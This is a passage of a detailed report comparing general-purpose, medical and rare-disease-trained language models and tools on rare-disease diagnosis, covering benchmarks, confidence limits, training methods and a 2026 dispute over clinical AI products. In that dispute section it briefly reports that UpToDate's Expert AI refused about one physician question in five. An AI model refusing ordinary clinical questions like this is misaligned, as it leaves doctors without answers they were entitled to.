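The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably include many of the published reports behind these cases. The team could not correct for that. Under the milder correction, the ranker beats the small models, but its lead over DeepSeek-V4 is not statistically clear. Under the stricter one, it clearly beats only the five weakest small models and falls behind DeepSeek-V4.

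The ranker also did better with incomplete descriptions. The team removed 30% of each patient's findings, starting with the most informative. The ranker's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell to 16.6%, while that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. Much of the frontier model's advantage over small models therefore seems to depend on having the most informative findings, which are often missing at an early visit.

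Exomiser's score of 13.3% is not directly comparable with the other scores. Exomiser had to rank the correct gene first among about 20,000, whereas the other systems had to name a disease. The team also did not correct Exomiser's score for shared sources.

In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared Exomiser with seven language models more evenly. They used 5,213 patients with a total of 378 diseases, taken from an earlier version of the Phenopacket Store. A program turned each record into a short description of the patient's sex, ages and findings, including findings that doctors had ruled out.

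To avoid subjective scoring, Reese and colleagues had software match each answer to a standard catalogue of diseases. Of 36 earlier studies they reviewed, 34 relied on people to judge the answers, and in one of those, two scorers agreed on only 66% of 80 cases. The researchers accepted a broader diagnosis, such as "geleophysic dysplasia" for "geleophysic dysplasia 2", from both Exomiser and the language models, because no system had the DNA data to tell such subtypes apart.

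| System | Right diagnosis first | In the first three | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser without DNA data | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best general-purpose model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Exomiser also led among patients with few recorded findings and among those with many. All four general-purpose models beat all three medical ones. The weakest medical model, MedFound-176B, got 0.1% right, but the researchers could not obtain the version fine-tuned for diagnosis.

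This is good evidence that Exomiser beat the general-purpose models of 2024 and early 2025 when both had the same findings. The size of its lead is less certain, because the profiles that Exomiser uses probably share sources with the patient records, as Jiang and colleagues found, and because Reese's team includes developers of Exomiser. Laboratories normally give Exomiser the patient's DNA data as well, though. With those data, it ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, according to a study that Reese and colleagues cite. Reese and colleagues did not break down their own results by prevalence, so their study does not show whether Exomiser's lead grows as diseases become rarer.

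### The effects of size and medical training

Knowledge overshadowing was worse in larger models, but in Jiang and colleagues' results, larger models diagnosed ultra-rare diseases more accurately. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 1.7% at 7 billion parameters to 4.3% at 32 billion, with nearly all of the gain between 7 and 14 billion. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy rose from 15.8% at 284 billion to 18.6% at 1.6 trillion.

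The difference between small and frontier models was also much larger for ultra-rare diseases than for less-rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B both scored 40.5% on less-rare diseases, but DeepSeek scored almost four times as high on ultra-rare ones. Size may be one reason, but DeepSeek is also a newer model with different training, and it may have memorised more of the published cases.

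Overshadowing may still play a part, because a larger model could have learned about many more rare diseases and still miss some of them by naming common ones instead. Jiang and colleagues classified 923 wrong answers from one small model and found that 87% named a disease not closely related to the correct one by genes or disease category. But they did not check whether the diseases named in the wrong answers tended to be more common than the correct ones.

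Medical training appeared to help less than model size in this study. On ultra-rare diseases, three of the five medical models scored no higher than the best small general-purpose models. The other two, Baichuan-M2-32B (7.6%) and OpenBioLLM-70B (6.7%), scored higher but were still well below DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

These models differ in many ways besides their medical training, so the most informative comparison is between OpenBioLLM-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which the team treats as the same base model with and without medical training. The medical version scored 1.0 percentage point lower on ultra-rare diseases (3.6% against 4.6%) and 2.7 points lower on less-rare ones. The one-point gap is only about nine patients out of 939, so it is weak evidence that the training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. OpenBioLLM-70B, a larger model with the same medical training, scored 3.1 points higher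 than the 8B version.

### When a model answers only if it is confident

A model with low overall accuracy could still be useful if a doctor knew which of its answers to trust. It could endorse its first answer for the patients it was surest about and leave the rest to a specialist. Jiang and colleagues show that there is a limit to how well this can work. Let *p* be the share of all patients for whom the model's first answer is right, and *c* the share of patients for whom it endorses that answer. Its accuracy on the endorsed answers, which they call selective accuracy, cannot exceed

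min(1, *p*/*c*)

because the endorsed answers cannot include more correct ones than the model produced in total.

Llama-3.1-8B correctly diagnoses 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, or 46 out of 1,000. Accepting only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence scores would leave 100 answers. At most 46 of these could be correct, so accuracy could not exceed 46%. A better measure of confidence cannot raise this limit, because it changes only which answers are accepted.

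| Model | Right on ultra-rare patients (*p*) | Highest possible accuracy on surest 10% | On surest 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 16% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 46% | 18% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 7.6% | 76% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.8% | 100% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% | 90% |

If a hospital wanted at least half of the endorsed answers to be right, none of the eight small models could achieve that for 10% of ultra-rare patients. Two of the five medical models and all the DeepSeek set-ups could in principle. If the hospital only needed the right disease to be among the first five answers, four of the eight small models still could not meet the requirement.

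A model's accuracy may also fall well short of its limit. Llama-3.1-8B could in theory reach 100% accuracy on the 3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases for whom its confidence is highest, but it reached only about 11%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones well, but it has so few right answers that it could reach at most 43% accuracy on the 10% of patients for whom its confidence is highest.

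The three DeepSeek set-ups were right for roughly 70% to 80% of the tenth of patients where their confidence was highest, if ties in confidence were broken in favour of correct answers. When ties were broken at random, only one of the three reached 50%.

For the phenotype rankers, the best signal of whether the top candidate was right was the gap between its score and the second candidate's. Among the tenth of patients with ultra-rare diseases who had the widest gaps, the team's own ranker was right 81% of the time and Exomiser 29%. The 81% figure uses the milder correction for shared sources, and it falls to 12% with the stricter one.

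This method also favours patients whose doctors have recorded many findings. In the team's sample, it selected none of the 217 patients with only one or two findings. Mira would have been in this group at four months, when her parents had noticed a single vague sign.

### Differences between test sets

A study's average score depends partly on how many ultra-rare diseases its test set contains. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. The average Recall@1 was 43.3%, but the results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular system's performance. Systems with retrieval, tools or fine-tuning averaged 52.5%, and models without them averaged 35.4%.

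The choice of test set made an even larger difference, with averages of 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. Nguyen and colleagues then checked how many of the diseases in each set are ultra-rare, which they define as affecting fewer than 1 person in a million. This cut-off is much stricter than the one Jiang and colleagues use.

| Test set | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Recall@1 of the best models without added tools |
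|---|---|---|
| Cases from the Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32.3–46.0% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 19.9–23.6% |

This fits the drop that Jiang and colleagues measured, but it is weaker evidence because the test sets also differ in other ways. MAC Medline, a set of 302 published cases, has about the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench (30.1%), yet models scored only 16% to 20% on it. Nearly every patient in MAC Medline has a different disease, whereas RareBench has several patients for many of its diseases.

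The two averages, which are 30 points apart, are also not fairly comparable because the RareBench average includes systems with added tools, while the Phenopacket Store average comes from two models without them. Across the test sets, accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the share of ultra-rare diseases. On that trend, the difference in this share between RareBench and the Phenopacket Store would account for about 14 of the 30 points. This estimate is rough because the researchers could find a prevalence for only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store.

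Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias, most often because the test cases might have been in the models' training data. They call for future studies to report accuracy by disease prevalence, as Jiang and colleagues have done.

### Scores for newer models

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published scores on rare-disease diagnosis for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families. The most recent results are for models they have since replaced.

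The highest recent scores for a general-purpose model come from *RareLens*, which tested GPT-5 on 8,567 cases. GPT-5 put the right disease first in 57.1% of them with the information from a first visit, and in 81.0% once it also had laboratory and imaging results. The gap between these figures and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.4% does not show that GPT-5 is the better model, because GPT-5 read written clinical histories instead of lists of HPO terms, and its cases were not limited to ultra-rare diseases.

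Test results made a similar difference for an older model, GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' RareArena study, which used published case reports, it ranked the right disease first in 33.1% of cases before diagnostic testing and in 64.2% with complete information. The two sets of cases were not identical, but the gap suggests that the stage at which a model is given a case can matter as much as the choice of model.

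Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, tested somewhat newer models on the easier task of choosing which of 30 medical specialties a patient should see first. Many cases had more than one acceptable answer. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 71.4% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 70.5% and GPT-5.1 in 69.5%. Qwen3-30B, a far smaller model, was correct in 69.3%, so choosing a specialty evidently requires much less knowledge of individual rare diseases than diagnosing them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would do on Jiang and colleagues' patients.

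DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better than the small models, so newer frontier models may well do better still on ultra-rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues have published their code and prompts, so other researchers could run the same test on newer models.

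## Whether medical language models beat general-purpose ones

In most tests so far, medical models have done no better than general-purpose ones on rare diseases, and often worse. Few of those tests separate the effect of medical training from that of a model's size or age. Developers usually train medical models on journal articles, clinical guidelines and exam questions. This could help with rare diseases, because they take up a larger share of medical journals than of the rest of the web. But most medical text is still about common diseases, and a general-purpose model may already have been trained on the same articles.

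### Comparing a medical model with its own base model

The cleanest way to measure what medical training adds is to compare a medical model with its base model, the general-purpose model its developers started from. Suppose a medical model answers 62% of questions correctly and its base model answers 63%. The medical training added nothing, but comparing the medical model with an older general-purpose model of the same size that scores 50%, or with a much larger one that scores 80%, would not show this.

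*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their base models. It also tested two medical models that read images, neither of which consistently beat its base model. Three of the nine model families in the study had been released without any published comparison with the base model.

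A paired test can still be unfair if both models get the same prompt, because the wording may suit one better than the other. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose each model's prompt separately, from up to 110 combinations of question format and worked examples. They counted a difference as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant. The table shows the share of all model and test-set pairings with each result.

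| Type of question | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Hospital notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Hospital notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Some of the losses probably had little to do with medicine, because the further training seems to have made some models worse at giving an answer in the expected form. When the researchers made each model choose an answer letter instead of writing freely, the medical models did worse on only 14.6% of the knowledge tests and better on 11% to 17%. The last row of the table is based on just 30 pairings, because full-length notes left no room for worked examples and the researchers had to drop five of the eight sets of hospital notes.

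Two medical models did much better than their base model, Llama-2-70B, on hospital notes. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B beat it on seven of the eight sets and Med42-v1-70B on six, and neither did worse on any. Llama-2-70B's developers had not trained it to follow instructions, but the further training of both medical models included conversations. They may have gained mainly by learning how to respond to a question, which a later general-purpose model can do without medical training.

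Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models then did 1.6% better on average on medical knowledge, but no better on hospital notes. The researchers suggest that the base models may already have trained on much of the same medical text.

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The questions also had a fixed set of answers, and none required picking one disease out of thousands. Still, the results show how easily a medical model can appear to have gained from its medical training when it has not. The Glasgow team's comparison of OpenBioLLM-8B with Llama-3.1-8B is the closest thing to a paired test on ultra-rare diseases. But Jeong and colleagues list the slightly older Llama-3-8B as OpenBioLLM-8B's base model, so the Glasgow pair differs in more than medical training.

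### Tests on rare diseases, and the problem of size

Zhao and colleagues compared their agentic system, DeepRare, with baselines that included two medical models, Baichuan-M1 and MMedS-Llama 3, and eight general-purpose models, four of them with explicit reasoning. Every model received a patient's HPO terms and named five diseases. To the researchers' surprise, the general-purpose models did better on average than the medical ones. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, had an average Recall@1 of 33.4% across the test sets.

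The gap was widest for diseases with ten or fewer cases in the test data. Zhao and colleagues found that Baichuan-M1 had a Recall@1 above 0.8 for 2.5% of these diseases, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 26.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

This is a coarse measure. For a disease with five cases or fewer, a model exceeds 0.8 only by getting every case right, and for a disease with a single case, one correct answer is enough. Having few test cases also doesn't mean that a disease has a low prevalence, since a fairly well-known rare disease may appear only once in the data. Still, a tenfold difference is too large for these details to explain.

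Size could explain it, though. Baichuan-M1 has 14 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, nearly 50 times as many. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models benefited from their size and from more varied training. Their comparison can help a doctor choose between these models, but it can't show whether medical training helped or harmed Baichuan-M1.

Medical models tend to be small because, as Jeong and colleagues explain, developers often build them as cheaper, open alternatives to the large commercial models, whose cost and handling of patient data worry hospitals. A hospital that can only run a small model on its own computers needs to know how a medical model compares with a general-purpose one of the same size. Medical models look better in this comparison. In the Glasgow study, Baichuan-M2-32B did somewhat better on ultra-rare diseases than a Qwen2.5 model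 of the same size. Both did badly, and they may differ in more than medical training, but this is one of the few results in favour of that training.

### MIMIC-RD

A test on real hospital notes gave the opposite result for models of similar size. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of records from a Boston hospital. They used a language model to search the notes for mentions of rare diseases, because more than half of the diseases in Orphanet have no direct match among the billing codes that many earlier studies used. The search found mentions for 223 patients. Four medical students checked each mention, and the team kept those on which at least three agreed. This left 192 instances of 120 different rare diseases in 145 patients.

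The team then extracted the patients' findings as HPO terms from the same notes and asked five open models for the ten most likely rare diseases. The table gives the share of disease instances that each model found, which the researchers call Hit@k. It works like Recall@k, except that one patient can have several correct answers.

| Model | Kind | First answer | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
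| Llama 3.3 70B | General-purpose | 20.3% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | General-purpose | 18.2% | 30.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | General-purpose | 13.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 9.5% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral | General-purpose | 6.8% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

Even the best model missed about 60% of the diseases when allowed ten attempts. OpenBioLLM, the medical model, found fewer diseases than three of the four general-purpose models did. Its size does not explain this poor result, because Qwen3, a general-purpose model, is less than half as large and found almost twice as many diseases with its first answer.

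Age might explain why OpenBioLLM-70B and Mixtral were the two weakest models, since they are also the two oldest. Eiz AlDin and colleagues conclude from the gap between OpenBioLLM and Llama 3.3 that biomedical fine-tuning does not necessarily improve rare-disease diagnosis. But OpenBioLLM is built on Llama 3, according to Jeong and colleagues, and Llama 3.3 is a later and better model. A proper paired test would have compared OpenBioLLM with Llama 3 itself. The result shows no gain from medical training, but it is only weak evidence that such training does harm.

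It does illustrate a practical drawback of medical models. Developers make them by adapting a general-purpose model, and by the time they finish, a better general-purpose model may be available. The medical model is then worth using only if its medical training added more than general-purpose models have gained in the meantime.

The scores are low partly because the test is hard. Each patient has about 128 findings on average, at least ten times as many as in the usual public test sets. A note on someone in hospital for pneumonia may mention a rare disease from years before, among dozens of unrelated findings. In Mira's case, a model would have to pick out the flat electroretinogram from among the coughs, rashes and blood results in her file.

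Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that nearly every patient had at least one finding that Orphanet lists for the correct disease. They take this to mean that the models usually had relevant information but failed to rank the disease highly enough. With 128 findings, however, a single match could easily be a common symptom such as fever. More tellingly, patients whose diseases the models found had many more of the typical findings than patients whose diseases they missed. The prompt asked only for rare diseases, so the models were presumably failing to tell rare diseases apart, or to recognise them in untypical patients, rather than choosing common diseases instead.

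### MedFound

The main evidence in favour of medical models comes from MedFound, which has 176 billion parameters, far more than most of them. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes how MedFound's developers trained it on medical texts and real clinical records. They then fine-tuned it to imitate how doctors reason towards a diagnosis, partly with examples of reasoning that the model had produced itself. Finally, they trained it to give answers that fit standard clinical practice.

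MedFound's developers compared it with other language models and with specialised diagnostic models across eight medical specialties. It did best on common diseases, on records from outside its training sources and on rare diseases. Ablations, in which they removed parts of the training, indicated that each main component contributed to its performance.

This is some evidence that medical training can help with rare diseases. It does not show that general medical training is enough, because MedFound's developers also trained it specifically to diagnose. That second step may well be decisive, since the version that Reese and colleagues tested lacked it and got almost none of their cases right. The two results come from different patients and different kinds of description, so comparing them can't measure how much the diagnostic fine-tuning added. But the comparison suggests that 176 billion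 parameters and a great deal of medical text are not enough to make a model good at diagnosis.

MedFound was also trained on real clinical records, unlike most of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested. Many of those were trained mainly on journal articles, which are written very differently from hospital records. MedFound's developers compared it with general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier, and the best models have improved a lot since then.

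### Clinical products against frontier models

Doctors are more likely to encounter specialised AI as a commercial product than as a research model. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, says an estimated 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate, a long-established reference work for doctors, has added a similar service called Expert AI. A study of these two products led to a public dispute in 2026 over whether specialised medical AI is worth having.

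The dispute bears only indirectly on rare diseases, because the study did not test them. The study also can't isolate the effect of medical training, because neither company has published its product's design, including which language model it uses and how that model was trained. According to the study's preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), both products rely heavily on retrieval. Either could be a medical model or a general-purpose model that retrieves from good sources.

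The team, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. This version included newer general-purpose models and used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores written answers against criteria set by doctors. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results.

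| System | MedQA, correct answers | HealthBench, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The general-purpose models had a clear lead on HealthBench, but OpenAI, whose own model scored highest, created that benchmark, and a panel of three AI models marked the answers.

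The third test used 100 real questions that physicians had asked a language model. Twelve clinicians, three per answer, judged the answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety without knowing which system had written them. The three general-purpose models clearly did best, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate did about as well as the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. UpToDate refused to answer one question in five, according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch*, so its ranking may partly reflect those refusals.

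### The objections and a rival study

OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and an apology. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, sets out its two main complaints. One is that the general-purpose models may have been trained on the answers to MedQA and HealthBench, because the questions are public. The journal's reviewers had already raised this point, and the researchers added the 100 real questions in response, so the objection weakens the first two tests but not the third. It would also matter less if OpenEvidence runs on a general-purpose model trained on the same questions, but outsiders can't check this.

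OpenEvidence also complains of a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stands by the results and disclosed its relevant interests as the journal requires. The preprint lists Oermann's consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini.

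UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the third test. The researchers had published their marking criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set. Spichak interviewed two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, but they still found the real questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that doctors may favour frontier models partly because those models write more fluently.

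The general-purpose models may also have had an advantage of several months in the published study. OpenEvidence and UpToDate have exactly the same MedQA scores there as in the preprint, for which Vishwanath and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's that November. They seem to have kept those answers while replacing the general-purpose models with newer versions.

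Later in June 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. It had 149 physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialties. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, so a system that won 45%, lost 20% and tied the rest would score 25 points.

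| System | Accuracy | Usefulness in care | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence still led among physicians who did not use it, and in comparisons where its answer was shorter. Its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points on 187 HealthBench questions. Brevity may partly explain GPT-5.5's poor results, because physicians tended to prefer longer answers and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

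The researchers have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the participants. It emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and they may have been unusually interested in such tools. Physicians who judged the same pair of answers agreed only modestly after correcting for chance.

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict with the NYU study, including the number of judges and how they marked. The source of the questions may matter most. General-purpose models won in the NYU study, which used questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while OpenEvidence won in Feng and colleagues' study, which used questions from OpenEvidence itself. Doctors probably ask each tool different kinds of question, and a company can tune its product to the questions it receives. Rodman, who uses both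 kinds of tool, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion.

Feng and colleagues also had three frontier models judge the same answers, and the results cast doubt on the NYU team's HealthBench scores. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but ranked the others very differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three models' combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07). The NYU team used different models as judges, so this does not prove that its scores are wrong, but it does show that rankings from a panel of AI judges can be unreliable.

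Diagnosing a rare disease is much more like Rodman's tricky case than like a question about a drug dose. Treatment and side effects were the most common theme in Feng and colleagues' questions, and none of the 20 examples they print is about identifying a patient's disease. One is about which infections are dangerous for people already known to have hereditary spherocytosis, a rare inherited blood disorder. OpenEvidence could be better at answering such a question without being better at suggesting the diagnosis.

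OpenEvidence has meanwhile continued to use one of the tests it criticised. In September 2026, its new Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 97.4%, so the test can do little to distinguish good systems from better ones. MedQA also provides a short list of possible answers to each question, whereas Mira's doctors had to think of Leber congenital amaurosis themselves.

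## Training a model on rare diseases

Further training on rare-disease cases has raised models' accuracy far more than general medical training has. But the gains are largest for patients who resemble the training cases, and it is unclear whether the trained models outperform the best general-purpose ones.

The two best-documented rare-disease models, RareSeek-R1 and RaDaR, were both built on existing open models, smaller than DeepSeek-R1, that the company DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

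### RareSeek-R1

Yang and colleagues chose a version with 70 billion parameters and first trained it on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, about 500 million tokens in all.

| Kind of text | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 48,852 | Mainly a children's hospital in Guangzhou and a shared data platform in Tianjin |
| Reference texts and guidelines | 35,722 | Textbooks, Orphanet, OMIM and similar sources |
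| Case reports | 30,101 | PubMed Central |
| Synthetic cases | 34,666 | HPO and Orphanet disease profiles |

The hospital records cover only 263 diseases, with an average of 186 records per disease. The patients' mean age was under four. The reference texts cover 6,820 diseases, so for most rare diseases the training data included descriptions and perhaps case reports, but no hospital records.

The second stage used 17,477 reasoning chains, which are step-by-step explanations that lead from a patient's record to a diagnosis. Clinicians wrote 500 of them. DeepSeek-R1 then generated another 20,000 using diagnostic guidelines. After GPT-4o screened these for contradictions and medical errors and clinicians reviewed the doubtful ones, 16,977 remained.

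Both stages used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a square table of *d* × *d* parameters, the corrected table is

*W* + (α/*r*) · *B* · *A*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and α sets the strength of the correction. Yang and colleagues set *r* to 8 and α to 32. A table with 8,192 rows and columns contains about 67 million parameters, but its correction has only 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,072 adjustable numbers, or 0.2% as many.

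The third stage is a form of retrieval that connects the model to a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, findings, genes and 635,439 genetic variants. In Mira's case, a program would look up the diseases linked to drifting eyes and a flat electroretinogram, put the most distinctive matches first and pass them to the model. The search starts from her findings, so it doesn't need the name of her disease.

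### RaDaR and preference training

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a version with 32 billion parameters on 49,170 published cases from RareArena and 104,666 synthetic ones. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reasoning for each case. If its first five answers included the right disease, the researchers kept its reasoning. Otherwise, they gave it the diagnosis, had it try again and kept the corrected version.

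RaDaR could therefore learn from cases that its teacher had failed on, which helps explain why it outperformed a model 20 times its size. However, reasoning written when the answer is already given may make a diagnosis look more obvious than it was.

Chen and colleagues then used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. They had the fine-tuned model attempt each of 4,750 cases several times and paired correct attempts with incorrect ones, which gave 14,250 pairs. If the model diagnosed Mira once with Leber congenital amaurosis and once with slow visual development, those two answers would form a pair.

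The method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ(β [log(π(*good*)/π₀(*good*)) − log(π(*bad*)/π₀(*bad*))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before preference training began, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. When preference training begins, π and π₀ are equal, so the square bracket is zero. If training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the bracket rises to log 4, or about 1.4, and the quantity falls.

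Preference training is better at helping a model use knowledge it already has than at adding knowledge it lacks. A case can yield a preference pair only if the model diagnoses it correctly at least once, so the training can make correct diagnoses more reliable but can't teach the model a disease it never names. RaDaR's ablations tested the synthetic cases instead of this stage, so we don't know how much preference training contributed.

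### How to build a synthetic case

RaDaR's synthetic cases start from Orphanet's disease profiles, which list each disease's findings with a label for how often they occur. To avoid producing the same textbook patient every time, a program varies the findings in several steps:

1. It picks up to three findings that most patients have, to serve as the core of the case.
2. It includes each of the other findings with a probability that matches its frequency label.
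3. It replaces up to three findings with broader terms, as a vague doctor might.
4. It swaps a few findings for ones from diseases with similar features.
5. If the list is long, it may drop a fifth or even half of the findings, to imitate an incomplete record.

The program also chooses an age that fits the disease. For Leber congenital amaurosis, it might keep the flat electroretinogram and the drifting eyes, replace "retinal dystrophy" with an unspecified problem with the retina, and add hearing loss, which is a feature of Usher syndrome.

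GPT-4o then turns the list of findings into a patient's story in two rounds. In the first, it isn't given the name of the disease, so it can't rely on the standard description. In the second, it is given the name and corrects anything implausible.

The researchers generated 30 sets of findings per disease. RareSeek-R1's synthetic cases are simpler, combining a disease's known findings with randomly chosen distractors.

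### What the training adds

As with medical models, the cleanest evidence that specialisation helps comes from comparing each model with its own base model. Yang and colleagues applied their two training stages to several open general-purpose and medical models, and every model improved on every test set. The table shows the average gains.

| Test set | Gain from rare-disease texts | Further gain from reasoning chains | Total |
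|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the training hospitals | 11.8 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Records from other hospitals | 9.6 | 7.9 | 17.5 |
| RareBench | 4.4 | 3.9 | 8.3 |

The researchers report these gains with a percent sign and don't specify whether they mean percentage points or relative increases. Percentage points fit their other results better. On records from the training hospitals, RareSeek-R1 reached a Recall@1 of 68.4%, and the next-best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 48.7%. Assuming RareSeek-R1's gain was about average, its base model would have scored about 56% if the gains are relative, which is higher than o1's score. If the gains are in percentage points, the base model would have scored about 47%, which is consistent with o1 ranking second. Results on the other two test sets also favour percentage points.

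The reasoning chains added almost as much as the texts did, although there were less than an eighth as many of them. This suggests that the models needed practice in using facts about rare diseases as well as the facts themselves. The effects of practice and facts can't be fully separated, because each chain also describes a patient and names the diagnosis, so the second stage taught some facts too.

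The gains are smaller on tests that differ more from the training material. On RareBench's lists of findings, the two stages together improved results by less than half as much as on records from the training hospitals. The models probably learned, in part, how those hospitals write their notes and which diseases they see most often. That knowledge is useful at those hospitals but may not help at another one.

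Two other teams compared their models with the base models. In *RareDxR1*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 14 billion parameters, using question-and-answer pairs about rare diseases, reasoning chains for RareArena cases, and finally reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts cases and a program rewards good answers. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to conduct a simulated consultation. The model questions the patient, orders tests, consults specialists and searches the literature before it gives a diagnosis, usually after 20 to 30 decisions. The table gives each study's accuracy scores, which for RareDxR1 are Recall@1.

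| Trained model | Test cases | Base model | After training | Best general-purpose model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareDxR1, from Qwen3-14B | RareArena | 32.7% | 55.5% | 44.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| RareDxR1, from DeepSeek's 14B model | RareArena | 25.8% | 52.3% | 44.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| RareDxR1, from Qwen3-14B | Boston hospital notes | 40.3% | 49.0% | 44.6% (Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro) |
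| TrustMed-RL, from Qwen3-VL-8B | Consultations built from RareArena | 16.3% | 37.1% | 54.2% (GPT-5) |

RareDxR1 shows the same pattern as RareSeek-R1. The version built on Qwen3 gained 22.8 points on RareArena, the source of its training cases, but only 8.6 on notes from the Boston hospital. Baichuan-M1, a medical model of the same size, scored 45.4% on those notes, so RareDxR1 led it by less than four points.

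Within RareArena, the results also depended on how many training cases each disease had.

| Training cases for the disease | Test cases | DeepSeek-R1 | RareDxR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 19.2% | 28.9% |
| 1 to 18 | 544 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 51.3% | 69.2% |

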